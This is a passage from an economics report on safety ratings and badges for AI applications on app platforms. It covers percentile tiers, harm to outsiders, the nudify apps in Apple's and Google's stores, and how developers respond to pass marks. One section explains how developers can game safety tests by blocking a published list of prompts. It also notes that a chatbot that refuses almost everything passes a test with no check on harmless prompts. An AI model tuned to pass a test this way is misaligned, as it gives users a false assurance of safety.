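taking the largest value over all the tiers. The denominator is smaller near the top, so a wide tier does more damage there. Lower down, the revenue from better products cushions the loss.

The formula also applies to badges that platforms already use. Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, marks its top 10, 3 and 1 percent, which by the formula secures about 66 percent of the best achievable revenue. Airbnb marks the top 10, 5 and 1 percent of homes and the bottom 10 percent, which secures about 68 percent. Neither platform's badges distinguish among the very large group that remains.

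Fixed thresholds do much worse by the same measure. Agrawal and colleagues proved that no finite set of quality thresholds can guarantee more than half of the best revenue, because the quality of every app in the catalogue might fall between the same two thresholds.

For example, suppose a platform divides a safety scale from 0 to 1 into four equal bands. One application in 100 scores 0.2 and the other 99 score zero, so all of them are in the lowest band. Each has 1,000 potential users. Two of these would pay up to $10 whatever the score, and the rest would pay up to $10 times the score they expect. With exact scores, the best application earns $2,000 and each of the others earns $20, for a total of $3,980. With the four bands, users expect a score of 0.002 from every application, and the total is $2,000. Five percentile tiers would put the best application among the top nine and bring the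 total to about $3,820.

This market is an extreme case, and the guarantee of one half is not a forecast. A platform that knew its catalogue could recover the whole loss by placing a threshold at 0.1. The percentages measure revenue, not safety. In this example, the percentile badge would earn the platform nearly twice as much as the bands by directing users to an application that scores 0.2 out of 1.

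### What a percentile says about risk

"Top 10% safest" tells a user that an application is safer than most others on the platform, but not how likely it is to cause harm. Suppose a platform lists 100 applications and knows each one's chance of leaking user data within a year. It gives one percentile badge to the safest 10, another to the next 40, and a "low risk" badge to every application with a chance of at most 1 percent. Then attackers find a flaw in software that all 100 use, and every application becomes five times as likely to leak. The percentile badges stay the same because the ranking hasn't changed, but any application whose chance now exceeds 1 percent no longer qualifies for the "low risk" badge.

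| Applications | Percentile badge, before and after | Chance of a leak before | Chance of a leak after | "Low risk" badge before | "Low risk" badge after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safest 10 | Top 10% | 0.1% | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Next 40 | Top half | 0.4% | 2% | Yes | No |
| Other 50 | None | 2% | 10% | No | No |

The expected number of leaks rises from about 1.2 to 5.9 a year. The number of "low risk" badges falls from 50 to 10, but no percentile badge changes. A hospital that used percentile badges to install only applications from the top half would take five times the risk without seeing any difference in the store.

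A percentile also depends on what else is in the catalogue. If a registry of 1,000 honest skills took in 1,184 malicious ones, the number found on ClawHub, and ranked them all at the bottom, its top 10 percent would grow from 100 skills to 218, and 118 more honest skills would gain a badge because the registry had become more dangerous. Bans have the opposite effect. If a platform with 1,000 applications removed the worst 200, its top 10 percent would shrink from 100 to 80, and 20 applications would lose their badges although they were as safe as before.

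The sizes of the five revenue-maximising tiers also suit safety badly, because they distinguish least among the applications at the bottom, where the dangerous ones are. A bottom tier of 30 percent of the skills that Liu and colleagues scanned would contain all 4,287 suspicious ones and more than 25,000 in which the scan found nothing. The scan found nothing in 94,093 skills altogether, so a "top 10%" badge based on it would have to go to about one in ten of those, chosen at random.

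Fixed thresholds also have weaknesses. They go out of date as attacks change, and if nearly every application passes, the badge no longer helps users choose between them. That matters less for safety than for sales, because it is still useful for a user to know that every calculator in the store is low risk. The platform can also add a higher tier later, as Energy Star did with "Most Efficient".

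A more serious problem is that the platform has to estimate risk to apply a risk threshold. Many scanners flag suspicious code but don't estimate the chance of a leak, so a platform may know that one application looks safer than another without knowing how safe either is. A percentile badge shows only how an application compares with others, but users may well read it as a promise of low risk. Such a platform could instead base its threshold on something it can check, such as whether an application refused every prompt in a published test.

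## Where the platform's revenue and users' interests part

A platform that chooses its labels to maximise revenue can leave its users worse off than another policy would. In the two-grade example with buyer types spread evenly from 0 to 3, the ban earns the platform the most and benefits users the least.

### What the ban costs users

Consumer surplus is what buyers' purchases are worth to them minus what they pay. In the example, a buyer of type m gains m − 1.50 from the lower grade and 2m − 4 from the higher one.

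If the platform discloses both grades, 200 of the 600 potential buyers buy the lower one. Their gains are spread evenly from $0 to $1, for a total of $100. Another 100 people buy the higher grade and gain between $1 and $2 each, for a total of $150. The combined gain is $250, or about 42 cents per potential buyer.

If the platform bans the lower grade, 200 people buy the higher one and gain between nothing and $2 each, for a total of $200, or 33 cents per potential buyer. If it pools the grades, only the lower one remains on the market, and 300 people gain between nothing and $1.50 each, for a total of $225, or about 38 cents per potential buyer.

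The ban makes no difference to the 100 people who would have bought the higher grade anyway. The 100 who switch to the higher grade lose $25 in total because they preferred the cheaper application. The 100 who buy nothing after the ban also lose $25 in total. Light and colleagues rank policies by revenue, which measures only what people pay, so these losses don't affect their ranking.

Prices in this example stay at cost whatever the platform does. If a ban raises prices, it also hurts people who keep buying the same thing. In the earlier example of a cleaning or ride-hailing platform, banning grade 3 raised the price of grade 4 from about 26 to 32 cents. The 514 people who would have bought grade 4 anyway pay about $32 more in total. Users' total gain is $225 with both grades on display, $211 with the two pooled and $177 with the ban, the same ranking as before.

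### Harm to people who never chose

Suppose that each use of a lower-rated application also costs outsiders h dollars, and that higher-rated applications do them no harm. Disclosure is then worth 250 − 200h dollars to society, while the ban is worth $200 whatever h is, so the ban is better once h is more than 25 cents. The pool is worth 225 − 300h dollars, which is always less than disclosure and is less than the ban once h is more than about 8 cents.

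| Policy | Revenue | Users' gain | Uses of the lower grade | Users' gain minus harm, at 10 cents per use | Users' gain minus harm, at 50 cents per use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disclose both | $700 | $250 | 200 | $230 | $150 |
| Pool both | $450 | $225 | 300 | $195 | $75 |
| Ban the lower | $800 | $200 | 0 | $200 | $200 |

The 25-cent threshold is calculated as if everything buyers pay were the real cost of supplying the applications. If 30 percent of the price is profit for the platform, and that profit counts as a gain to society, the threshold falls to 10 cents.

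The platform's revenue doesn't depend on h. If types are spread evenly, the platform bans the lower grade even when h is zero and the ban makes users worse off. With the exponential distribution used earlier, society would gain from a ban once h passed about 23 cents, but the platform earns more by keeping the lower grade even if h is $10. The same platform may therefore ban too much in one market and too little in another, and it can't tell from its revenue which mistake it is making.

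Disclosure can't fix this, because it works through the user's own interest. A rating helps someone avoid an application that would harm her. In the example, people who buy the lower grade gain 50 cents each on average, and they still do if they learn that every use costs a stranger $1. The stranger doesn't see the rating or decide whether to buy. Some users would care about the stranger, and a company might avoid a badly rated application to protect its reputation, but the users who do the most harm often want to do it.

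If each use causes less than 50 cents of harm, a charge equal to the harm would do better than a ban or disclosure. Liability is one way to impose such a charge. At 25 cents of harm, for instance, the charge would leave society with $212.50 instead of $200, because people who valued the cheaper application enough could still buy it. At 50 cents or more, nobody would buy it with the charge added, so the charge would have the same effect as a ban.

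### When a published rating raises the price

Publishing ratings is best for users in the two-grade example partly because competition keeps prices at cost. A developer without close competitors can raise its price after a good rating.

In the earlier example of two applications without competitors, publishing the ratings raised the developers' revenue from $10,000 to $14,000, and the whole $4,000 came at users' expense. When the ratings were hidden, both applications cost $5, so the 400 people who would have paid $10 regardless of the rating gained $5 on each. Publishing the ratings raised both prices to $10, and no user gained anything.

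Edward Schlee found in 1996 that even if consumers and a monopolist receive the same information, consumers can lose from it because the monopolist changes its price. He also found that they gain if demand and costs are both linear. In *When Public Information Helps Consumers* (2026), Kuwahara worked out exactly which patterns of demand lead to each result.

In Kuwahara's model, everyone sees a public message about the product and the seller then sets one price for all. Each buyer's value for the product rises in a straight line with their type m. Let F(m) again be the share of buyers below type m and f(m) the density, and define

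r(m) = (1 − F(m)) / f(m) and φ(m) = m − r(m).

Economists call φ the virtual type. It measures what the seller gains by extending sales down to type m, after subtracting the discount that everyone above m then gets too. More information always helps consumers, or at least never hurts them, if and only if

φ′(m) + r(m) φ″(m) ≥ 0

for every m at which the seller might draw the line between buyers and non-buyers. Kuwahara assumes that φ is rising there, so the condition can fail only if φ bends downward sharply enough. The seller itself never loses from more information, because it could always ignore it.

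Consumers usually gain because good news increases sales even after the price goes up, and these extra sales happen when the product is worth more. Bad news cuts sales, but buyers lose less from those missed purchases because the product is worth less.

Suppose a medical dictation app costs its developer $10 per user. Users' values for the app are spread evenly between $6 and $16 if its safety rating is bad, and between $8 and $18 if it is good. Each rating is equally likely. If the platform publishes the rating, the developer charges $13 after a bad one and $14 after a good one, and 1,000 potential users gain a total of $625 on average. Without a rating, the developer charges $13.50 and they gain $612.50. The condition holds because an even spread makes φ a straight line, but publishing the rating increases users' gain by only 2 percent in this example.

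Kuwahara gives an example in which the condition can fail. The product costs 1 to supply, and a buyer values it at m plus either a low or a high amount, with equal probability. Buyers' values of m follow the Beta(3,3) distribution, which is symmetrical between 0 and 1, with most buyers near the middle. Full disclosure is best for both buyers and the seller if the two amounts are 0.6 and 0.8, but it leaves buyers worse off than no disclosure if they are 0.8 and 1.

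The product is more attractive in the second case, and the seller serves up to 69 percent of buyers, compared with at most 53 percent in the first. Kuwahara proved that for many common distributions, information helps buyers whenever sales stay small enough. For this distribution, that is guaranteed when the seller serves up to about 61 percent of buyers.

The best policy for buyers in the second case is much like a shared badge. The platform always sends the good message when quality is high, and sends it about 36 percent of the time when quality is low. A platform that wanted to help its users might therefore deliberately publish a slightly vague rating.

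By Kuwahara's formulas, however, full disclosure reduces buyers' gain by only about 0.006 percent in the second case and increases it by about 2.5 percent in the first. The example proves that disclosure can hurt users through prices, but it is a poor reason for a platform to hide its safety ratings. The two applications without competitors do much more damage, but they fall outside Kuwahara's model, which assumes that the seller never finds it worthwhile to serve everyone.

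### The information buyers would choose for themselves

A buyer facing a monopolist would not want to know everything, even if the information were free. *Buyer-Optimal Learning and Monopoly Pricing* (Roesler and Szentes, 2017) models what she would want to know, assuming that the seller knows how well informed she is but not what she has learned.

In their example, the product costs nothing to supply and its value to the buyer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. A buyer who knew nothing about the value would expect 0.5, so the seller would charge 0.5 and she would gain nothing on average. If she knew the exact value, the seller would still charge 0.5, but she would buy only half the time and gain 0.125 on average. With the partial information that is best for her, the price falls to about 0.2, she always buys, and she gains about 0.3 on average.

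The buyer's estimates of the value range from about 0.2 to 0.87, and within that range doubling the price halves the chance that she buys. She always buys at 0.2 and buys half the time at 0.4, so the seller earns the same on average from any price in the range. Roesler and Szentes assume that it charges the lowest.

This information doesn't help the buyer choose, because she buys the product no matter what she learns. She sometimes pays more than it turns out to be worth. The information is useful only for lowering the price.

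Buyers may not be able to arrange this for themselves, though. In *Learning Before Trading*, Ravid, Roesler and Szentes (2021) model a buyer who privately pays for information, at a cost that rises with how much she learns. As the cost falls toward zero, the outcome approaches the one that is worst for both buyer and seller when information is free.

A public safety rating is also poorly suited to giving one buyer partial information about her own tastes. The result applies better to a private recommendation than to a badge the developer can also see. It holds only if the product is always worth buying at some price, which is not true of an application that steals passwords.

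### What changes when the quality is safety

Suppose one application in ten is malicious and leaves its user worse off by 5, while the rest are worth 0.5 on average, as in the example of Roesler and Szentes. An application picked at random is then worth 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 5 = −0.05, so a buyer who can't tell which ones are malicious should refuse it even for free. Vagueness about the honest applications can get her a better price only once she knows which ones are malicious. That would favour banning the malicious applications and saying less about the differences among the honest ones.

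In the two-grade example, making the lower grade malicious removes the disagreement over the ban. Informed users don't buy malware, so disclosure and the ban both bring in $800 and leave users with $200. A pool brings in nothing, because users expect to get malware. Kuwahara's condition still holds, since the model allows a product to have negative value for some or all buyers.

Those results still assume that users read the rating correctly. Suppose they see that an application has the lower grade and treat its quality as 1, but its true quality is 0.875. The same 200 people buy it. Their average type is 2, so they overestimate its value by 25 cents on average, and their total gain under disclosure falls from $250 to $200, the same as under the ban. If they overestimate the lower grade by more than this, the ban is better for them as well as for the platform.

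The threshold is 25 cents, as it was for harm to outsiders, because a cost that users leave out of their decision has the same effect on the total whether it falls on them or on someone else. Disclosure can reduce the costs that fall on users if they understand what is disclosed.

Users can easily make errors of this size when the harm is rare. A 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $5,000 costs 50 cents on average, and a user who treats the risk as zero is already past the threshold. Reviews won't correct the mistake quickly, because after 2,000 people have used such an application, there is still an 82 percent chance that none of them has lost anything.

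The average also understates the problem for anyone who can't afford to lose $5,000, and some losses can't be repaired with money. A platform that lists a slow note-taking app can wait for complaints and then warn people. If an app leaks users' messages about suicide, a warning after the first complaint comes too late for those users. That is a reason to check for such faults before listing an application, and to refuse it when the checks are inconclusive, even if that keeps out some safe ones.

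Harm to outsiders weakens the earlier results more than any of this. In the 100-application example, the platform doesn't put its badge on everything only because users won't install applications that are bad for them. If the harm falls on other people, the platform can give all 100 the same badge without losing an installation. Voluntary disclosure by developers fails for a similar reason. It works only if users think worse of a developer who publishes no audit, and someone looking for an undressing app has no reason to do so.

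### What each kind of fee rewards

How a platform charges also affects how strict it is. Teh compares the quality standards platforms set under several kinds of fee with the standard that would be best for the platform, sellers and buyers together. As in the Steam example, a looser standard means longer searches for buyers and higher prices.

Both effects hurt a platform that earns a fixed amount per sale, sells advertising or charges users a subscription, because each drives buyers away. Teh calls these fees volume-aligned. A platform that charges sellers to be listed can collect more when their profits are higher, so it may prefer the looser standard. Teh calls these fees seller-aligned.

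A percentage commission falls somewhere between the two. If c is the seller's cost per sale and r is the platform's percentage, the platform's income is proportional to

markup × sales + c / (1 − r) × sales.

The first term rises and falls with sellers' profits, and the second with the number of sales. If the commission is 30 percent and a product costs 7 cents per sale, the second term has a weight of only 10 cents per sale, so the platform's interests are close to its sellers'. If the product costs $3.50 per sale, the weight is $5, and the platform cares mostly about the number of sales.

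| How the platform earns | What it wants more of | Its quality standard in the model |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee per sale, advertising or user subscriptions | Sales or users | As strict as it should be |
| Fixed percentage, low cost per sale | Seller profit | May be too loose |
| Fixed percentage, high cost per sale | Sales | As strict as it should be |
| Percentage that the platform chooses | Sales | As strict as it should be |
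| Listing fee for sellers | Seller profit | May be too loose |
| Listing fee plus a fee per sale | Seller profit, which it can raise through the fee | May be too loose if the cost per sale is high |

This seems to contradict the finding that a platform that earns from use has reason to give safe and risky applications the same badge. The models differ in what users can find out. Buyers in Teh's model spot defective products before buying, while users in the 100-application example can't tell which badged applications are risky and install them all.

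In Teh's model, a defective product is worth nothing to the buyer but does no damage. Nothing is lost by rejecting one, and there are always enough other sellers, so the best standard is the strictest one available. The model leaves out buyers who would happily take a cheaper application, such as someone with an old laptop. It also leaves out outsiders, such as someone who appears in a photograph, and a standard that is right for the platform, sellers and buyers may still be far too loose for them.

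Teh also assumes that all buyers value what the platform offers equally, which leaves out a problem Michael Spence described in 1975. A monopolist chooses quality to suit the customers who are only just willing to buy, while the best choice would suit the average customer. If people hesitating to buy an AI application worry about its price and regular users worry about their data, a platform may set its safety standard to suit the hesitant buyers rather than the regular users.

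### Undressing apps in two stores

The best-documented case of stores taking a commission on harmful AI applications involves "nudify" apps in Apple's and Google's stores. The Tech Transparency Project investigated these apps three times in 2026, using ordinary searches in January and April. *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026) describes its October investigation, which used the accounts of an invented 13-year-old boy.

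| | January | April | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the group searched | Terms such as "nudify", plus a list from CNBC | Top 10 results for 7 terms | Top 15 results for 14 terms |
| Apps that could undress people | 55 on Google Play and 47 in the App Store | 20 of 49 on Google Play and 18 of 46 in the App Store | 135 |
| Downloads | 705 million | 483 million | 5.5 billion |
| Apps' total revenue | $117 million | $122 million | $3.9 billion |
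| What the stores did | Google removed 31; Apple said it removed 28 | Google removed 7; Apple removed 15 | Google suspended apps; Apple tightened its rules |

Thirty-eight of the January apps were in both stores, so there were 64 different apps. The October searches used more terms and went further down the results, so the increase to 135 doesn't show that the problem doubled.

The revenue figures come from the analytics firm AppMagic and cover everything the apps sold, not only undressing. The October apps averaged about 40 million downloads each, so many of them are probably general photo or video editors. The stores take at most 30 percent of these totals.

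For the January apps, the stores' commission was no more than 5 cents per download. If one download in 100,000 led to a fake nude that its victim would have paid $5,000 to prevent, the harm would cancel out the commission on all 100,000. The harm is much larger than the commission, but it falls on the victims rather than the stores.

Both companies say they prohibit these apps. After the April report, a Google spokesperson said the company investigates violations when people report them. Apple declined to comment on that report. In October it told the Tech Transparency Project that it removes developers who add undressing features after review, a practice it called "a malicious tactic known as bait-and-switch". Three days after the group asked for comment, Apple added an explicit ban on apps that make intimate images of people without their consent.

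In July, San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, demanded that Apple and Google remove 13 AI nudify apps from their stores, according to TechSpot's *San Francisco warns Apple and Google to stop profiting from AI nudify* (2026). Chiu accused the companies of being accomplices in selling illegal deepfakes, because they host the apps, handle the payments and keep a commission. He estimated that they had earned millions of dollars from it. Google said it had removed all five of the apps on its list and had suspended hundreds of others. Apple removed three of its eight and told the developers of four more to fix their apps or have them removed.

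Apple and Google removed dozens of these apps within days of the January report, and Aquino says that Google cuts off the advertising and income of apps it removes for this reason. This suggests that the stores had not chosen to profit from them. But the commission may still affect how hard a store looks for such apps, because testing thousands of apps is expensive and untested apps keep earning the store money. The Tech Transparency Project found the April apps by searching for obvious words, and the stores' autocomplete suggested terms that led to more. Apple, which sells all the advertising in its own store, was still showing ads for some of them above the search results.

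Publishing safety ratings would probably have made things worse. None of the face-swapping apps tested by researchers at Cornell and Georgetown openly advertised undressing, TechSpot reports. Public ratings would therefore have shown people which apps could do it. The investigators' findings led to removals by putting pressure on the stores, not by changing what users chose.

Removing an app from a store stops new downloads, but the October investigation found that apps already on the test phones kept working after Apple and Google had removed them.

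## How developers respond to thresholds and grades

A developer who knows what a platform rewards can make an application safer, stop improving it, or change only the part that the platform measures. The models of pricing and persuasion omit these responses because they hold each application's safety fixed.

### What a pass mark rewards

Suppose users pay $1 for each point of safety they expect an application to have. A developer with skill k spends s²/(2k) dollars per user to reach a safety score of s, so each point costs more than the last. Four developers have skills of 2, 4, 6 and 8.

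If the platform publishes exact scores, each developer improves the application until its score equals the developer's skill, because another point would then cost more than $1. If the platform publishes only whether an application reached a pass mark of 7, users can't tell a 7 from an 8, so the developer with skill 8 stops at 7. The developer with skill 4 also reaches 7, spending about $6.13 to earn $7, because a lower score would earn nothing. The developer with skill 2 would have to spend $12.25 to pass, so it does no safety work.

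| Developer's skill | Exact scores | Pass mark of 7 | Badges at 3 and 7 | Ban below 3, exact scores above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 7 | 8 |
| Average | 5 | 5.25 | 5 | 5.25 |

The pass mark gives slightly higher average safety than exact scores, but that average includes an application with no safety at all. Users never see that application if the platform bans those that fail, but if the platform only withholds a badge, the worst application on the list is less safe than it would have been with exact scores.

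Adding a lower badge at 3 gives the weakest developer something to aim for. It also gives the developer with skill 4 an easier option, so that developer drops from 7 to 3. Exact scores reward improvement at every level, but they give no developer a reason to improve beyond what users will pay for.

*Incentivizing Agents through Ratings* (Xiao 2024) shows that the bunching in the table occurs whenever developers control their quality exactly, because they choose only the lowest quality that earns a given label. Which policy gives the highest average quality depends on how many developers are skilled. If three of the four had skill 8 and one had skill 2, a pass mark of 10 would give an average of 7.5, compared with 6.5 for exact scores and 6.75 for the ban below 3. If three had skill 2 and one had skill 8, the same pass mark would give 2.5, compared with 3.5 for exact scores and 4.25 for the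 ban. Xiao proved that a pass/fail test gives the highest average quality of any non-random rating when ability is concentrated at the top. When ability is concentrated at the bottom, the best such rating sets a minimum that even the weakest developers will meet and reveals exact quality above it.

*Optimal Quality Certification* (Zapechelnyuk, 2020) had already shown that simple systems are best under standard assumptions: either pass/fail or "quality assurance", which keeps products below a standard off the market and reveals the quality of the rest. A platform could provide quality assurance by banning the applications with the lowest grades and publishing the grades of the others. This approach may suit AI applications better than a high pass mark, because weak developers seem to be common, judging by the security flaws Mawson reports in AI-generated applications.

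### When luck affects the score

Real tests are imprecise, so an application's chance of passing changes gradually around the pass mark. *Delegation Rights* (2026) shows in a model that the effective standard becomes stricter when a certifier measures an AI agent's risk with some error and wants to be confident that the agent meets a limit. If the limit is 10, the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and the certifier requires a 95 percent chance of passing, the agent's true risk can be no more than about 8.4. A developer slightly better than the limit still gains from improving, because that makes an unlucky failure less likely, but a developer far from the limit on either side gains almost nothing.

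In economics, moral hazard means that one side can't see how much effort the other makes. Saeedi and Shourideh (2020), in *Optimal Rating Design under Moral Hazard*, study which rating draws the most effort from a developer when the platform sees only a noisy result. If effort makes better results steadily more likely, the platform should publish every result, because giving different results the same rating only weakens the reward for effort. If effort mainly prevents extreme results, as maintenance does, the platform should reveal the poor results and give the good ones a single shared rating.

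Suppose a test gives an application a result of 0, 5 or 10, and the application is worth that many dollars to its user. When developers take more care, results of 0 and 10 both become less common.

| | Result 0 | Result 5 | Result 10 | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful developer | 10% | 70% | 20% | $5.50 |
| Careless developer | 30% | 40% | 30% | $5.00 |

When the platform publishes exact results, a careful developer earns 50 cents more per user than a careless one. If the platform gives 5 and 10 the same label, and users expect developers to be careful, an application with that label is worth about $6.11 on average. A careful developer gets the label 90 percent of the time and earns $5.50, while a careless one gets it 70 percent of the time and earns $4.28, a difference of $1.22. If the platform instead gave 0 and 5 the same label, a careless developer would earn $6.06, more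 than a careful one.

This is a censorship policy, like the one that suits a platform that earns from use, but its purpose is to make developers more careful. The label must not cover the bad results. The extra care may not be worth its cost. If it costs $1 per user and makes the application worth only 50 cents more to that user, it is worthwhile for society only if it also prevents at least 50 cents of harm to other people.

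### eBay raises the bar

The best field evidence on a stricter badge comes from eBay, which replaced its "Powerseller" badge with a "Top Rated Seller" badge in September 2009. The new badge required a longer sales record and very few complaints or low ratings. The share of sellers with a badge fell from about 10 percent to 4 percent.

In *Raising the Bar*, Hui, Saeedi and colleagues (2019) compared the effects of eBay's new badge criteria across roughly 400 product categories. They applied the criteria to sellers who had badges the month before, and found that the share who would lose them ranged from under 10 percent to as much as 50 percent, depending on the category. They then checked whether categories that lost more badges changed more. They measured quality by the share of a seller's transactions that drew positive feedback, which is harder to inflate than eBay's public score because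 it also counts buyers who leave no feedback.

Existing sellers as a whole did not improve significantly, but those who lost the badge did. Over the six months after the change, their quality rose by about 0.4 percent for every extra 10 percent of badges that their category lost. The improvement came from sellers who won the badge back within three months, whose quality rose by 1.2 percent, while those who stayed without one showed almost no change. This fits the idea that a threshold mainly affects sellers just below it. However, comparing these two groups is partly circular, since a seller had to improve its record to win the badge back. From the seventh month, sellers who had never lost the badge were also improving in the more affected categories, which a simple model of a pass mark doesn't predict.

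Prices moved as the theory suggests. Within three months, sellers who lost the badge were charging about 3 percent less relative to those who had never had one, and sellers who kept it were charging about 3 percent more. The label may not have caused all of this change, because the new badge also brought a 20 percent discount on eBay's fees and a higher place in search results.

A stricter badge may also change who enters the market. When many decent sellers lose their badges, buyers think better of sellers without one, so weak sellers have more reason to join. Hui says in *Market design and third-party certificates* (2023), an American Economic Association article, that a higher bar brings in more very good sellers and also more very bad ones. In the 2019 version of the study, the quality of the best fifth of new sellers rose significantly, but the decline among the worst was too small to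 distinguish from chance. If a stricter badge does attract weak sellers, a platform that uses one has reason to ban unsafe apps too, because the badge alone could draw in careless developers.

In a later experiment, described in *From High Bar to Uneven Bars* (Hui, Liu and Zhang, 2023), a large online marketplace added a badge below its existing one, with lower requirements and less weight on past sales. Good new sellers attracted more buyers, improved their service and became more likely to earn the top badge later. Some established sellers who found good service harder to provide let their service get worse and settled for the new badge, as the developer with skill 4 does in the first table. Whether sellers tried harder overall depended on how much weight the requirements gave to a seller's history.

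### Refrigerators at the Energy Star line

Energy Star is a voluntary American label for products that use little energy. To qualify, a refrigerator must use a set percentage less electricity than the legal maximum. That percentage rose from 10 to 15 in 2004 and to 20 in 2008. Houde (2022), in *Bunching with the Stars*, collected data on the energy use of refrigerator models on sale between 2003 and 2011 and found two clusters, one just meeting the legal limit and the other just meeting the Energy Star standard. Few models did better than Energy Star required.

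The clusters moved when the standard changed. The Environmental Protection Agency, which runs the program, usually announced a new standard a year ahead, and manufacturers brought out models that met it within that year. They went beyond the current standard mainly when they knew a stricter one was coming. The label still saved energy. Refrigerators that met the 2008 standard used 504 kilowatt-hours a year on average, compared with 615 for those that had never qualified.

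Manufacturers had good reason to meet the threshold and go no further, because the label itself let them charge more. In 2010, 21 models unexpectedly lost the label after a competitor reported that a faulty test had understated their energy use. Their recommended prices fell by about 6 percent, although the refrigerators hadn't changed. Some of that drop may reflect the correction to their published energy figures. Across three separate comparisons, Houde estimated that the label raised prices by 1 to 6 percent.

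American refrigerators also carry a mandatory label that estimates each model's running cost, but models still clustered at the Energy Star threshold. Houde's earlier work found that some shoppers use the detailed label, others look only for the star, and many ignore both. If a platform publishes an exact safety score next to a badge and most users look only at the badge, apps could cluster at the badge's threshold too.

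Bunching was weaker for dishwashers and clothes washers, which have to meet limits on both energy and water. From 2007, many clothes washers did clearly better than the standard required. Houde conjectures that manufacturers find it harder to just meet a standard when it has two measures. The same may be true of safety tests, which can also measure more than one thing.

### New developers without a track record

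Ratings that depend on a history of sales or reviews can shut out new developers. Vellodi (2026), in *Ratings Design and Barriers to Entry*, models a market in which buyers go to the best-rated firms first. New firms have to wait for customers while they build a reputation, so fewer find it worth the cost of entering. Vellodi found that consumers can gain if the rating system stops collecting reviews of a firm once its rating is high enough. Some mediocre firms then keep a good rating forever, but the larger number of firms makes up for it.

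The result assumes fixed prices. If prices can adjust, publishing everything is best. Vellodi suggests the result might apply to apps because most are free. In December 2024, 97 percent of apps on Google Play were free. But extra firms help in the model because each firm can serve only a limited number of customers. Popular chatbots rarely run out of room for new users, so this argument for hiding information is weaker for software than for services like plumbing.

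A platform may also hide information to attract suppliers. In *Information Provision in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis, Papanastasiou and Zhang study a platform where nobody knows a new provider's quality until someone hires it. Suppose 30 of 100 new providers are good, and services elsewhere are good half the time. Ignoring prices, customers won't hire anyone labelled "unknown". If the platform moves 40 providers it knows to be good into the "unknown" group, 70 of the 140 are good, and hiring one is as attractive as going elsewhere. New providers then get work, so more of them join, and the platform discovers more good ones.

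Bimpikis and colleagues show that this can substantially increase a platform's transactions when customers or providers have good alternatives. It can also replace much of the commission discount a platform might otherwise offer newcomers. Proven providers are worse off, as are customers who hire bad ones.

Giving new applications the same safety label as those with a clean record is too dangerous. An attacker's new skill would get that label too, and the platform would find out that it steals passwords only after it had stolen some. A platform that vets applications can do better by testing each new one before anybody installs it. ClawHub can audit a skill with no users as easily as one with a million.

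A badge based on tests could even help newcomers. On eBay's British site, Elfenbein and colleagues found that the "top rated seller" badge helped sellers with short records most, especially where few others had it. A small developer with a safe application might therefore gain more from a published rating than a famous one would, provided it can get tested. Reviews are a worse way to help newcomers. *Harvesting Ratings* describes how low-quality newcomers can set low prices to collect good reviews, which makes reviews less informative and discourages good newcomers from entering. An attacker could collect good reviews in much the same way by giving away a working calculator.

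### Tuning an application to the test

Evidence from eBay and Energy Star can't establish how AI developers would respond to published safety grades. Some developers have already gamed platforms' checks. Attackers inflated the ratings of their skills on ClawHub, and Apple says some developers add undressing features after their apps pass review. Those cases involve deception, so they are weak evidence about honest developers who want a better grade. The claims below about honest developers are inferred from other markets and from theory.

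Developers can tune software to pass a test more easily than manufacturers can tune a refrigerator. Suppose a platform publishes 200 prompts that ask for dangerous advice and gives a badge to every chatbot that refuses them all. A developer can block those 200 prompts in an afternoon and leave the chatbot just as likely to answer when someone rephrases them. Economists call this window dressing, because it improves the score without improving the product.

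Saeedi and Shourideh show when a change of grading can help. If tuning to the test and real improvement shift scores in exactly the same way, no choice of tiers can reward one without rewarding the other, and the platform needs a different test. If they shift scores differently, merging some scores can help. For instance, if perfect scores come mostly from developers who tuned to the test, the platform might give everything above 95 percent the same label.

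*Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about academic journals, now that AI has made polished papers easy to write. In its model, peer review moves authors toward substance only if reviewers give polish little enough weight, and it always does if they see through polish completely.

The simplest remedy is to publish the kind of request an application must refuse but use new prompts for each test. A chatbot that answers one dangerous request in 20 would pass a test of 20 new prompts 36 percent of the time, and a test of 60 only about 5 percent of the time. The developer could improve those odds only by making the chatbot refuse more such requests, including ones nobody has written yet.

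Platforms can also check a developer's inputs, such as whether it paid for a security audit. Inputs alone don't guarantee good results, so the best pass/fail test in Camboni and Carnehl's model combines the two. A product passes if its results are very good, or if they meet a lower minimum and the developer also made the required investment. For example, a platform might accept a chatbot that refuses 99 percent of new dangerous prompts, or one that refuses 95 percent and has had a proper audit. Google tests inputs when it requests records of hostile prompts, but developers could fill those records with easy prompts if Google relied on them alone.

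One way to judge a criterion is to ask what a developer would do to meet it as cheaply as possible.

| Published criterion | Cheapest way to pass | What users gain |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses every prompt on a public list | Block those prompts | Very little |
| Refuses new prompts of a stated kind | Refuse that kind of request in general | Protection from that kind of harm |
| Refuses dangerous prompts, with no test of harmless ones | Refuse almost everything | Some safety, but a useless application |
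| Has a privacy policy | Write one | Little, unless someone checks it |
| Code contains nothing that looks like a password | Reword or delete the text | Protection only if the password was real |
| Asks only for the access its task needs | Give up the extra access | Smaller losses if something goes wrong |
| Outsiders can't read its database | Close the database | Private messages stay private |

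Registries of agent skills already use some criteria that developers can meet without making users safer, and others that reward real improvements. One Vercel skill failed its audit over what looked like placeholder access tokens in its examples. Its developer could probably get it to pass by rewriting the examples, but nobody would be safer. ClawHub's risk level depends largely on how much power a skill has, so the developer of an honest skill can often lower it by asking for less access, which helps users even if an attacker later takes over the skill. Anthropic's "Verified" label gives developers less to work toward, since better security alone won't earn it.

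Bunching just above the pass mark does little harm when the criterion is yes-or-no, such as whether a database is closed to the public, because a developer who meets it has fixed the problem. It matters more for refusal rates, because an app that refuses 99 percent of harmful requests is safer than one that refuses 95 percent. A platform could publish the refusal rate itself, or copy Energy Star and announce next year's higher pass mark in advance.

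## Whether users notice safety labels and act on them

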